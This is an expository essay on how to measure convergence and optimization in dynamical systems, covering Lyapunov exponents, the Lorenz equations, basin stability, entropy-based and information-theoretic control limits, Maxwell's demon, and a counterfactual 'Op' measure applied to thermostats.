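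Long-run exponents don't depend on the metric, as *Characterizing two-timescale nonlinear dynamics using finite-time Lyapunov exponents and vectors* (2008) notes, but finite-time exponents can depend on the metric, the starting state and the duration. The paper deals with temporary growth by leaving out a brief period at the start. That is reasonable if the experimenter cares only about where the system ends up. But if the system has a deadline, or would break if x ever reached 10, temporary growth may determine whether it reaches its target.

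A distance can also ignore some differences completely. Er, Trimpe and Muehlebach (2025), in *A Systems-Theoretic View on the Convergence of Algorithms under Disturbances*, measure how far an algorithm is from its goal either by the error in its parameters or by the value of the function it is minimizing. In the square-root program, runs that start at 1 and −1 end at √2 and −√2, about 2.83 apart, but (x² − 2)² is zero at both, so the runs have converged by function value. *Contraction Analysis and Control of Polynomial Dynamical Systems* uses the term semicontraction for systems in which gaps shrink in some directions but not necessarily in others. The Lenia patterns that recovered their shape but not their heading may be an example.

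### The Lorenz equations

In a chaotic system, trajectories can converge in one sense while they separate in another. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a highly simplified model of a layer of fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The variable x is the strength of the circulation, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z is how far the temperature profile departs from a straight line.

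Each of the three equations damps its own variable, at rates of 10, 1 and 8/3. The volume of a small region of starting states therefore shrinks at a proportional rate of 10 + 1 + 8/3, or about 13.67 per unit of time, wherever the region is. After one unit of time, the volume is about a millionth of what it was.

Shrinking volumes are not enough for convergence. If a rule multiplies x by 1.5 and y by 0.1, each step shrinks areas to 15 percent of their previous size, while gaps in x grow without limit. Lorenz showed that all trajectories of his system end up inside a bounded region. Because volumes also shrink, the trajectories approach a set with zero volume, the Lorenz attractor. But Lorenz cautioned that a shrinking volume doesn't have to shrink to a point, and may just flatten into a surface.

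In this system the blob flattens and stretches. Hartl calculated the three exponents as 0.905, 0 and −14.57, which add up to −13.67 as they should. A tiny gap in the growing direction doubles about every 0.77 units of time, while a gap in the shrinking direction practically vanishes. *Lyapunov analysis of strange pseudohyperbolic attractors* (2018) reports nearly the same values and describes the result as expansion in two dimensions combined with contraction in a third. So on average, lengths and areas grow, and only volumes shrink. *Contraction theory* (2026) treats shrinking lengths, areas and volumes as different kinds of contraction, and extends the idea to the fractional dimensions between them.

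The system also has no stable resting state. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026), a tutorial, shows that its three fixed points are all unstable with these parameters. A typical trajectory circles one of them several times, crosses over to circle another, and goes back and forth at irregular intervals.

Lorenz found that the peak value of z in each circuit almost exactly determines the next peak. He idealized the relation as a rule for a number M between 0 and 1:

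next M = 2M if M is below ½, and 2 − 2M if it is above

Each circuit doubles a tiny gap between trajectories, so the exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per circuit. An error of 0.001 in measuring M makes the prediction practically worthless after nine or ten circuits.

Whether perturbed runs of the Lorenz system converge therefore depends on the outcome variable. They converge very quickly from nearly everywhere if it is the distance from the attractor, but separate until they are practically unrelated if it is the position at a given time, or even just which of the two fixed points the trajectory is circling. Under Flint's definition, the system is an optimizing system for the attractor as a whole but not for any particular place on it. How impressive that is depends on how one measures the size of the attractor as a target set.

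### When chaotic runs stay together

Even a positive long-run exponent doesn't ensure that an experimenter will see the runs separate. Pradas and Pumir's group simulated 15,000 small particles that started at different positions on a line and were carried along it by the same randomly fluctuating flow. With their parameters the exponent is positive, so neighboring particles must eventually separate. Yet for more than half of the simulation, a tenth of the particles were crowded into a stretch 1/4000 as long as the line, and at some moments as many as 70 percent were.

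This happens because the exponent is an average, and finite-time exponents vary widely around it. Even after more than three times the characteristic separation time, about a third of them were still negative. *Convergent Chaos* argues that the gap between the lowest exponent in a sample and the average shrinks only as 1/√t, where t is the measurement time, and grows slowly with the number of trajectories. Someone who runs enough trials and looks at the most convergent ones can therefore find convergence over long periods in a chaotic system. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a review of a kind of neural network, likewise describes finite-time exponents as a distribution that narrows onto the long-run value as the measurement gets longer. Reporting the distribution is safer than reporting a single number.

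### How far the system can be pushed

Exponents concern tiny gaps, while many of the perturbations that matter for targeting are large. The roboticist Russ Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, gives a simple system where the difference is easy to see:

dx/dt = −x + x³

Suppose x changes according to dx/dt = −x + x³. Near 0, the x³ term is negligible and gaps between trajectories shrink at a rate of 1, which gives an exponent of −1. At x = 1 the two terms cancel, and beyond it x grows without limit. Only trajectories that start between −1 and 1 return to 0. If we divide the x³ term by 100, the exponent at 0 is still −1, but the edges of the basin move out to −10 and 10. So the rate of return near an attractor does not determine how large a push the system can absorb.

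Tedrake uses a Lyapunov function to prove where the edges are. Like the energy of a pendulum with friction, a Lyapunov function is positive everywhere except at the resting state and always decreases along trajectories. V = x²/2 works here because it changes at the rate −x² + x⁴, which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0. The proof covers all of these starting states without simulating any of them.

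The same method can handle uncertainty about the system's rule. If the coefficient of x³ may be anything from 0.75 to 1.5, runs that start within about 0.82 of 0 are still certain to return to it. If an unknown constant between −0.25 and 0.25 is added to the rate instead, the resting point moves, so the system may no longer return to 0, but a run that starts within 0.82 of 0 will stay within that distance.

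For most systems nobody knows a suitable Lyapunov function, so researchers have to estimate the basin by sampling. Peter Menck and colleagues proposed a measure called basin stability in 2013. The experimenter chooses a probability distribution of perturbations, draws many of them, and measures the fraction after which the system returns to the attractor. The result depends on the chosen distribution as well as the system. If perturbations put Tedrake's system anywhere between −2 and 2 with equal probability, its basin stability is 0.5. If the range is −10 to 10, its basin stability is 0.1.

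Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, compare basin stability with a number of other measures. Several of them can be worked out exactly for Tedrake's system, with pushes between −2 and 2:

| Measure | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic return time | Time for a small gap to shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7 | 1 |
| Reactivity | Fastest initial growth rate of a small gap | −1 |
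| Minimal critical shock | Smallest push from which the system doesn't return | 1 |
| Basin stability | Fraction of pushes from which it returns | 0.5 |
| Finite-time basin stability | Fraction from which it returns to within 0.01 by time 5 | 0.41 |

The last two differ because a run that starts just inside the edge moves away from it slowly. A run takes about 4 units of time to get within 0.01 of zero when it starts at 0.5 and about 6.5 when it starts at 0.99, and the time increases without limit as the start approaches 1.

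Morr and colleagues tracked these measures in three models as they slowly changed a parameter, using 100,000 starting states for each setting. One model represents the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm, salty water north. As more fresh water enters, the basin stability of the present strong circulation declines smoothly to zero. The median time to return from a perturbation first rises, as expected, but then drops sharply just before the collapse. The researchers suggest that by then the shrinking basin has lost the starting states that would have taken longest to return. The median alone would therefore make the circulation seem to be recovering its resilience.

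In a predator-prey model, basin stability is still well above zero when the state in which both species survive suddenly disappears, so it gives no warning of the loss.

Their remaining example, Lorenz's 1984 model of atmospheric circulation, can have three attractors at once: a fixed point, a cycle and a chaotic attractor. Nearly all states in the chaotic attractor's basin get close to it by the deadline, but many states in the other two basins do not get close to their attractors in time. Trajectories can thus reach an attractor quickly and then separate on it.

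### Tangled basins

Basin stability depends on the volume of a basin but not on its shape. A pendulum with an iron bob swinging above three magnets eventually comes to rest near one of them because of friction, and the effect of a small push there fades. But if the bob is released from farther out, it may swing past the magnets many times first, and a tiny change in the release point can change which magnet it ends up at. If the magnets are identical and evenly spaced, each has a basin stability of about one third. It would also be one third if the basins were three neat wedges and almost no small push changed the outcome.

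The square-root program has a mild version of this problem. Starting estimates between 0 and about 15.9 lead to √2. Just above that, a step overshoots zero and the program ends at −√2. Above about 21.0 it overshoots twice and gets back to √2:

| Starting estimate | Where the program ends up |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15.9 | √2 |
| 15.9 to 21.0 | −√2 |
| 21.0 to 22.12 | √2 |
| 22.12 to 22.35 | −√2 |

The bands keep alternating, each about a fifth as wide as the one before, and converge at about 22.4, where the estimates begin to grow without limit. When a basin boundary is fractal, as the pendulum's is, similar layers appear at many places along it, and magnifying them reveals more layers.

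One way to measure how tangled the boundary is is to pick starting states at random, shift each by a small distance ε, and count the fraction that change their destination. For a smooth boundary, this fraction is proportional to ε, so halving the shift halves the fraction. For a fractal boundary, it is proportional to ε raised to a power below 1. If the power is 0.1, halving the fraction requires a shift about 1,000 times smaller, so controlling the starting state more precisely would do little to make the destination more predictable.

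Riddled basins are more extreme because a positive fraction of the states near any state in the basin lead to a different attractor, no matter how small the neighborhood. These cases need a looser definition of an attractor, since the usual one requires all sufficiently close trajectories to approach it. Sampling can still estimate the basin stability of such an attractor, and the estimate might be high because the basin may fill a large part of the state space. But in Flint's terms the system would have almost no robustness, because an arbitrarily small perturbation could send it to a different target.

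### Rates of approach and targeting

If a system is steering toward something, its rate of contraction helps determine how well it copes with repeated disturbances. Suppose someone pushes the one-variable system by up to 1 at every step. With a = 0.5, each push loses half its remaining effect with each later step, so the total error from the pushes can't exceed 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is 2. With a = 0.984, the rate of the square-root program near its answer, the same pushes can add up to an error of 62.5. Er and colleagues prove a bound of this general form for algorithms that converge when undisturbed. Their proof requires only that the runs approach the solution, not that they contract toward one another.

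However, the rate at which trajectories converge does not depend on the value they approach. Changing the 10 in the rule next x = 0.5x + 10 to 12 makes every run converge to 24 instead of 20, at the same rate. The effect of the starting point fades quickly, but the system does not counteract the change in its surroundings.

If two identical unheated rooms start at different temperatures, both approach the outside temperature, and the gap between them shrinks exponentially. Two rooms with thermostats set to 20 degrees also converge, so both pairs pass a test that perturbs only the starting temperature and requires a negative exponent. But if it gets 10 degrees colder outside, the unheated rooms end up 10 degrees colder, while the heated rooms stay close to 20 degrees as long as their furnaces are powerful enough.

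## Measuring convergence as lost entropy

A Lyapunov exponent compares two runs that start a tiny distance apart. Entropy describes a whole collection of runs at once, and the runs may differ for any reason, so an experimenter can vary the weather as well as the starting temperature. It measures how uncertain someone would be about the state of a run picked at random:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of a state, and the sum is over all states. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

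Suppose a ball is equally likely to start at any of eight spots in a valley. The entropy of its starting position is 3 bits, so three yes-or-no questions are enough to locate it. If the ball rolls to the bottom from all eight spots, its final state is certain and has zero entropy, so the system has lost 3 bits. If four of the starts lead to one hollow and four to another, the final entropy is 1 bit, for a loss of 2. If seven lead to the bottom and one leads out of the valley, the loss is about 2.5 bits.

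Entropy depends on the number of states and their probabilities, but not on how far apart the states are. Eight runs that end a millimeter apart still have 3 bits of entropy if the experimenter counts their endpoints as different states. For a continuous quantity, the experimenter therefore has to choose a resolution. For example, suppose x in the one-variable rule with a = 0.5 starts anywhere between 0 and 8 with equal probability, and all values between the same two whole numbers count as one state. The runs occupy eight states at the start, then four, two and one after the next three steps, so the system loses 1 bit per step. This matches its Lyapunov exponent of −1 in base-2 logarithms. After the third step the runs keep contracting, but the entropy can't fall any further at this resolution.

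### Information about the perturbation

Outcomes can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the perturbation. To separate these, the experimenter can calculate the mutual information between the perturbation D and the outcome O:

I(D; O) = H(O) − H(O | D)

The last term is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once someone knows the perturbation. Mutual information is therefore low when outcomes converge and high when different perturbations lead to different outcomes.

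The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used this idea, without the formula, to compare regulators in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagines choosing between two water baths after testing each for a day against similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record gives no information about the heating and cooling it went through. Similarly, if an automatic pilot is good enough, the passengers can't tell whether the air outside is gusty.

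With eight equally likely perturbations, the two measures come out as follows:

| What the system does | Outcome entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the same outcome every time | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches one of four outcomes, each from two perturbations | 2 | 2 |
| Reaches a different outcome for each perturbation | 3 | 3 |
| Reaches one of eight outcomes at random, whatever the perturbation | 3 | 0 |

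The bottom row shows why establishing convergence requires low outcome entropy as well as low mutual information. A chaotic system can also produce low mutual information if the experimenter doesn't know the perturbation exactly. With Lorenz's idealized rule for successive peaks, someone who records each starting value only to the nearest thousandth will find almost no mutual information between the start and a peak many circuits later, even though the system has amplified every difference between starting values.

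### Yudkowsky's bits

The definition of optimization that Flint contrasted with his own has a different measure in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes, counts those that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divides by the total number, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm. The best of eight outcomes scores 3 bits, and the worst scores zero.

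Yudkowsky's measure can disagree with lost entropy in both directions. Suppose an elevator in an eight-story building goes down to the ground floor whenever the power fails. If it is equally likely to be on any floor at the time, it loses 3 bits of entropy. But for a passenger who wants to be as high up as possible, the ground floor is the worst outcome, so the descent scores zero. If the elevator instead always starts on the ground floor and the passenger takes it to the top, its entropy is zero before and after, but the trip scores 3 bits.

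When an observer doesn't know the ranking, Yudkowsky suggests inferring it from some of the evidence and then checking whether it helps predict the rest. He also argues that we don't need to say a coin wants to land heads if we can simply say that it always does. He considers it useful to describe something as an optimizer when perturbations make the intermediate steps hard to predict but a narrow final outcome remains predictable, which is close to the convergence test.

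A commenter objected that a high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. If any optimizer that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, then an outcome of only 10 bits is evidence that there isn't one, even though an outcome that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

### Why everything can't converge at once

The laws of classical mechanics are reversible. A complete description of a closed system at one moment, called its microstate, determines its past as well as its future. So two different microstates can never turn into the same one, because then the later microstate would have two different pasts. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) point out in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* that fine-grained information therefore can't be created or destroyed.

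The ball in the valley seems to break this rule only because the description leaves out most of the system. Friction warms the ground and the air in a slightly different pattern for each starting spot. In a complete description, the eight starts still lead to eight different microstates. Lorenz's equations can likewise shrink volumes because they leave out the molecules of the fluid.

Two binary digits are enough to show how part of a reversible system can converge. Call them X and M, and let the rule be that they swap values:

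| X and M before | X and M after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

No two rows have the same result, so the rule is reversible. If M starts at 0, X always ends at 0 and M ends with X's old value. An observer who looks only at X sees perfect convergence. But if M is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, X is equally likely to end at 0 or 1, so it hasn't converged at all. In a reversible system, a subsystem can converge only if another part of the system has room to store the differences that the subsystem loses.

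Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that determines whether the world is saved. Someone who doesn't know its position can force it to 1, but has to get rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps by sending a photon of waste heat into space. This is acceptable because nobody cares about the photon. He argues that if people cared equally about every physical detail, the second law of thermodynamics would make optimization impossible.

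### Where the differences go

Daniel C, who works with Ebtekar on these questions, distinguishes three ways for an agent to reduce the entropy of a subsystem without violating reversibility. Maxwell's demon, a nineteenth-century thought experiment, can illustrate all three. The demon controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass only from left to right, so eventually all of the gas is on the right.

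One way is for the demon to store the differences in its memory. A molecule now on the right may have started on either side, and the gas no longer shows which. Since the past must be recoverable from the complete present state, the demon's memory has to record the starting side. If 100 molecules were each equally likely to start on either side, the gas loses 100 bits of entropy about which side they are on, and the memory gains at least 100 bits. A demon with only 60 blank bits would have to stop before all the molecules were on the right.

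Another way is to release the differences as waste heat. The demon can clear its memory and carry on, but this passes the entropy to the surroundings. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so erasing 100 bits releases at least about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. This is far less energy than a person or a furnace uses, but better engineering cannot reduce it to zero.

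The demon can also use information that it already has. Suppose it starts with a correct record of which side a molecule is on. The molecule's side and the record have 1 bit of entropy each, but the total is only 1 bit because they always match. If the demon uses its record to put the molecule on the right, the molecule's entropy falls to zero and the record still has 1 bit. The total is unchanged, so no entropy has to go elsewhere at that point. But the demon had to get the record from somewhere. Daniel C notes that when the usual demon stores the differences in memory, we can divide its work into copying information about the gas and then using that copy.

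A system that keeps converging therefore needs a continual supply of blank memory or some other kind of order. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, describes this need in a cell copying its DNA. Nucleotides that start out scattered through the cell end up in a precise sequence. Each time the cell adds a nucleotide, its earlier location affects the final shape of the nearby enzymes, and copying can't continue unless something restores those enzymes. Animals take in order as glucose and oxygen and expel disorder as carbon dioxide, water and heat.

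### How much a regulator can absorb

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how far a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes. He presents it as a game in which a disturbance picks a row of a table, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Here is a small table of the kind he has in mind:

| Disturbance | Outcome of response α | Outcome of response β |
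|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

A regulator that wants outcome a can get it after disturbances 1 and 2. After 3 and 4 it can't, and the best it can do is make both of them end in the same outcome, such as c. So four disturbances lead to at least two outcomes. The reason is that no outcome appears twice in the same column. The regulator can therefore produce a given outcome after at most as many disturbances as it has responses. In general, if V is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities,

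V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

With eight disturbances and two responses, for example, at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits remain, or four outcomes.

A thermostat can handle many kinds of weather without violating the law, even though its furnace is only ever on or off. If it sets the furnace on or off every ten minutes, it has 64 possible patterns of response in an hour.

The law also has to allow for passive protection. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who watches an opponent and parries each attack, with a tortoise, whose shell makes many different blows equally harmless. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the limit is lower by log₂ k. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica Web, calls this reduction buffering. A ball in a valley ends up in the same place from every start without choosing a response, so buffering accounts for all of its convergence.

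Dewhurst's *The Status of Requisite Variety* (1991) calls the law a limited tautology and objects to treating it as an empirical truth. Ashby would have accepted some of this, since he says that the law does not depend on experiment and only states which tables are possible. Whether it is informative about a particular regulator depends on the amount of buffering, which has to be found by experiment.

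Touchette and Lloyd proved a related limit that makes the role of information explicit, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They compare two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the system, like a timer that runs a furnace from six to eight every morning. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, acts on a measurement. If X is the state of the system and C is the state of the controller after the measurement, then

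entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without feedback + I(X; C)

Each bit of measured information can therefore remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Their example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. If the controller doesn't measure the state, neither action reduces the entropy. With a perfect sensor, it can flip the system whenever the state is 1, so the system always ends at 0 and loses 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, the system ends in the wrong state equally often. That leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits. The sensor's mutual information with the state is also 0.53 bits, so this controller removes as much entropy as the limit allows.

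Controllers don't always reach the limit. If the system starts in state 0 nine times out of ten, its initial entropy is only 0.47 bits. The same sensor now supplies 0.21 bits of information, but the controller still leaves the system in the wrong state 10 percent of the time, so the entropy stays at 0.47 bits.

Lost entropy alone doesn't show targeting, because a system can lose entropy without anything measuring its state and responding to it. If the controller could reset the system to 0 from either state, it would remove the whole bit without a sensor, much as friction does for the ball in the valley. But the limit implies that if a controller removes more entropy than its actions could remove without feedback, it must have used information about the state. To draw this conclusion, the experimenter has to know which actions the controller can take. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic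 approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd also specify that the open-loop maximum must cover every possible distribution of starting states, including the narrower ones that remain after a measurement.

In the longer paper they apply the limit to a chaotic system, the logistic map:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

The researchers followed about 10,000 trajectories with r = 3.7825. At first the entropy of their positions grew at a steady rate set by the Lyapunov exponent, and it leveled off once the trajectories had spread over nearly the whole range. Then they turned on a controller that makes small changes to r whenever x is close to 0.7355, a value where x would stay if undisturbed. The trajectories quickly gathered around that value and the entropy fell.

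While the controller is running, the map still amplifies small differences by an average factor of about 1.5 per step. To hold x within an interval of a given width, the controller therefore has to measure x to within about two thirds of that width. In the simulations, a sensor that rounded x to a grid came close to this limit, while one with random errors did noticeably worse. A system that amplifies differences on its own can therefore still converge when combined with a controller, provided the controller gathers information at least as fast as the system amplifies uncertainty.

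One might want more from a controller than low entropy. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to a wider class of cost functions, which can account for how undesirable each state is as well as how uncertain it is.

### Small compared with what?

The valley removed 3 bits of entropy because the example had eight equally likely starts. With 1,024 starts, the same valley would have removed 10 bits. Any measure of how much a system narrows its outcomes depends on which possibilities the experimenter counts.

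One way to exploit this is to add dummy variables, which the commenter Adam Gleave raised as an objection to Flint's definition. Ten binary variables that start at random values and always reset to zero add 10 bits to the entropy a system loses. Similarly, a real program that keeps setting a variable to zero erases 8 bits if the variable takes up one byte of memory and 64 bits if it takes up eight. The difference is physically real, because the computer has to get rid of the extra entropy as heat, but it doesn't make the program any better at steering.

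The mutual information between perturbation and outcome is less vulnerable to this trick. If the outcome variable is the position of a ball, adding dummy variables that don't affect the ball leaves the mutual information the same. However, a system that withstands one mild disturbance scores zero, the same as one that withstands a thousand severe ones, so a score of zero doesn't show how difficult the disturbances were to withstand.

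*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a post by four researchers trying to connect Flint's definition to decision theory, replies to Gleave differently. It treats the state space as the set of possibilities that some agent has in mind, which excludes the dummy variables because nobody has a reason to think about them. Whether something is an optimizing system, and how strong a one, then depends on the observer. The researchers accept this drawback because they want to know when thinking of something as an optimizer helps an observer predict it.

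They also doubt that a target set has to be small. Suppose the target is the lowest centimeter of a valley 100 meters wide. By width, it is a ten-thousandth of the valley. But if we measure its size by how likely the ball is to end up there, it is nearly as large as a set can be, and a more reliable optimizer makes its own target larger. One commenter suggested measuring the target by how likely it would be without the agent. The researchers agreed this might work in some cases but thought it could be hard to specify what would happen without the agent.

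Another commenter proposed using the entropy of the final distribution instead. The researchers replied that for continuous quantities this also depends on how one describes the space. Suppose the side of a cube of ice is equally likely to have any length between 0 and 8 centimeters, and melting halves it. The entropy of the side's length falls by 1 bit, but the entropy of the cube's volume falls by 3 bits, because halving the side divides the volume by eight. Length and volume describe the process equally well. Calculating entropy relative to a standard distribution avoids the problem, but requires choosing that distribution.

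### Where the system ends

An observer also has to decide what belongs to the system. Samengo argues that this decision makes goal-directed behavior appear. If the system is the gas alone, Maxwell's demon reduces its entropy, and we can quite accurately describe the gas as wanting to shrink. If the system includes the demon and its memory, the entropy stays constant and there is no goal. Similarly, we say a plant grows because we count what grows every spring as the plant and exclude the dead matter it drops every autumn.

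Samengo holds that goal-directed behavior and entropy loss in an open subsystem always occur together. If many starting states lead to a small set of final ones, an observer can call that set the goal. An observer can conclude that a car is driving itself only if it reaches its destination from arbitrary starting points and in varying traffic, so one trip across town isn't enough. Once the entropy loss has been verified, nothing else is required, so on this account the ball in the valley and the elevator that goes down when the power fails also have goals.

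Samengo acknowledges that a system can easily meet this condition. The essay adds a practical restriction that observers ascribe goals only where doing so helps them predict with little effort. If the demon worked only on some days, the theory that the gas wants to shrink would fail on the others, and an observer would do better to learn about the demon.

Samengo concludes that purposeful agents exist only as constructs of observers. That seems stronger than the argument supports, because the observer's choice of border doesn't determine what happens inside it. Drawing a border around the balls on a billiard table, for example, won't make their final arrangements converge. The gas and the demon also differ wherever the observer draws the border, since only the demon gathers information and acts on it.

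### The entropy of a single state

All the entropies so far require a probability distribution, which describes either how often the experimenter produced each state or how uncertain someone is about the state. Daniel C finds this unsatisfactory because the number of molecules a demon can still sort depends on how much free memory it has, and that number shouldn't change when someone else changes their mind about what the memory contains.

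Daniel C proposes using algorithmic entropy instead. In its simplest form, this is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed computer print a description of the state. A gas with all its particles in one place has low algorithmic entropy, because a short program can print the same position repeatedly. The description has to be coarse-grained, meaning it assigns each microstate to one of a set of small cells. Ebtekar and Hutter use a version by Péter Gács, which adds the logarithm of the cell's volume to account for differences in cell size.

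If the demon's record of 100 molecules happens to alternate between left and right, a short program can replace it, which frees most of the demon's memory. No program can shorten a record that has no pattern. The amount of space the demon can recover therefore depends on what is in its memory, not on anyone's beliefs.

The result still depends on the choice of computer. A state's entropy can differ between two computers by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Ebtekar and Hutter consider a deliberately pessimistic case in which the translator is 12 gibibytes long. In physical units, the difference is then less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, whereas a gram of water has an entropy of about 4 joules per kelvin. But 12 gibibytes is about 100 billion bits. Realistic translators are much shorter, but even one of 1,000 bits would make the measure useless for a valley with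 eight starting spots. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest program, so in practice we can only find upper limits on its length.

Algorithmic entropy doesn't directly measure convergence. Suppose a device always overwrites a 1,000-bit memory with the same randomly generated secret key. If all starting contents are equally likely, the memory loses 1,000 bits of ordinary entropy, which is the most it can lose. But printing the key takes a program about 1,000 bits long, and so does printing a typical starting state, so the algorithmic entropy hardly changes. The two measures agree if the program can read the key from the device, because a few instructions are then enough to print the outcome.

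## Comparing with what would happen without the controller

A shrinking gap between runs or falling entropy shows that the runs are converging, but neither shows which part of the system is responsible. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint deliberately avoids this question by treating engine and object as one system.

Often, though, people want to know whether one part of a system caused the recovery. A chilled room may warm up again because of its thermostat or because heat came through the wall from the apartment next door, and the temperature record can look much the same either way. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a baseline, which is how the temperature would have changed after the same disturbance if the thermostat had been absent or unable to respond.

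### Freezing one part of the system

J Bostock, who hoped eventually to analyze neural networks this way, proposed a measure based on such a comparison in 2022. It treats a system as a network of variables that affect one another over time. The experimenter chooses a variable n to disturb, a variable m to watch, and a part A whose contribution is in question, and then does three runs:

1. Run the system undisturbed, and record m and everything A does.
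2. Change n slightly and run the system again, letting A respond as it normally would. Note how much m has changed.
3. Make the same change to n, but force A to repeat the values recorded in the undisturbed run. Note how much m has changed this time.

The measure compares the two changes:

Comp = (change in m with A free to respond) / (change in m with A frozen)

Op = −ln |Comp|

Strictly speaking, Comp is the limit of this ratio as the change to n approaches zero. Op is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If A dampens the disturbance, Comp is between −1 and 1 and Op is positive. If A makes no difference, Comp is 1 and Op is 0. If A amplifies the disturbance, Op is negative.

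Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees removes a tenth of the remaining error at each step, and the room starts at 15. The disturbance is to start it one degree warmer:

| Run | Start | After ten steps | Change from the undisturbed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 15 | 18.26 | – |
| Disturbed, thermostat free | 16 | 18.61 | 0.35 |
| Disturbed, thermostat frozen | 16 | 19.26 | 1 |

Comp is therefore 0.35, and Op is 1.05 nats. A device that added a tenth of the error at each step would increase the one-degree difference to 2.59 degrees, giving an Op of −0.95 nats.

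The frozen thermostat still supplies exactly the heat it supplied to the colder room, so the room in the bottom row ends up closest to 20 degrees. Op measures how much a part reduces the effect of a disturbance, which can differ from how close the part brings the system to a target.

Now suppose the walls also leak heat, so that each step removes 5 percent of the difference between the room and the outdoors. A one-degree difference between two runs shrinks to 0.20 degrees after ten steps with the thermostat free and to 0.60 with it frozen. The total contraction is 1.63 nats, of which Op is 1.11 and the remaining 0.51 comes from the walls. A thermostat disconnected from the furnace would have an Op of zero, even though the two runs would still converge.

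Both changes in the ratio are in the same variable at the same moment, so the units cancel. For tiny disturbances, Op stays the same even if the experimenter replaces m with its logarithm. Entropy differences and finite-time Lyapunov exponents lack this advantage.

### Freezing a part and removing it

If the baseline is instead what happens with a part removed altogether, the bottle cap looks like an optimizer again. *Defining optimization*, a page by a group of agent foundations researchers, also raises this problem.

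Freezing the cap, however, makes no difference. If someone scoops out a spoonful of water and puts the cap back on, the bottle ends up a spoonful short whether or not the cap is free to respond, so Comp is 1 and Op is 0.

The result is the same for Filan's liver. Suppose the disturbance is that the person's employer goes bankrupt. Forcing the liver to do what it would have done without the bankruptcy wouldn't change the person's income. But if we forced the person's brain to behave as if the bankruptcy hadn't happened, the person would keep commuting to an office that had closed. So Op for income is positive for the brain and roughly zero for the liver.

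### A thermostat with limited power

Unlike a real thermostat, the one in the example can supply any amount of heat, so Bostock also simulated one with limited power and a target of 25 degrees. When the temperature is more than θ degrees from the target, this thermostat heats or cools at a constant rate p. Within θ degrees, the rate falls in proportion to the remaining error.

With p = 1 degree per unit of time and θ = 1, the rule gives these results at time 10:

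| Starting temperature | Temperature at time 10 | Op (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | Almost exactly 25 | 6 |
| 25 | 25 | 10 |

The room that starts at 10 degrees gets full heating the whole time, but its thermostat scores zero on Op because a room that starts at 11 also gets full heating, and the two are still one degree apart at the end. Op is positive only for rooms that reach the band between 24 and 26 degrees before time runs out.

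To capture what the thermostat does over a wider range, Bostock calculated the integral of 1 − Comp over all starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees:

| p | θ | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19.961 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 19.611 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9.980 |

Halving the thermostat's power halves the integral, while halving the width of the band hardly affects it. Bostock gives the general value as 2pt, where t is the time allowed. This is simply the number of degrees by which the thermostat narrows the range. With the thermostat frozen, rooms that start 40 degrees apart stay 40 degrees apart. With it working at p = 1, the coldest room warms from 5 to 15 and the hottest cools from 45 to 35, so the range shrinks by 20 degrees. (The small shortfalls in the table presumably come from the finite time steps of the simulation.)

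One could also measure this narrowing directly, without a frozen run, but Bostock points out that this requires comparing distances at the end with distances at the start. That is easy with temperatures but works less well for something like water going down a plughole, which the surroundings would squeeze together anyway.

### The Lorenz equations again

Bostock also tried the measure on Lorenz's equations, where nothing looks like a controller. The part that can vary is the parameter ρ, which Lorenz set to 28.

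Bostock's published equations mistakenly give the rate of change of x as σ(x − y) instead of the standard σ(y − x), with σ = 10. With the sign reversed, x would move away from zero rather than settle there as it does in Bostock's simulations, so the simulations presumably used the standard equation. Bostock also counts three stable equilibria when ρ is between 1 and 24.74, but one of the three, the equilibrium at zero, is unstable.

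When ρ is 0.8, every trajectory settles at zero. Bostock chose x as the part to freeze, disturbed the starting value of y, and measured the effects on y and z. Op was negative for both, which means x was making the effects of the disturbance larger than they would have been with x frozen, even though all the variables were converging.

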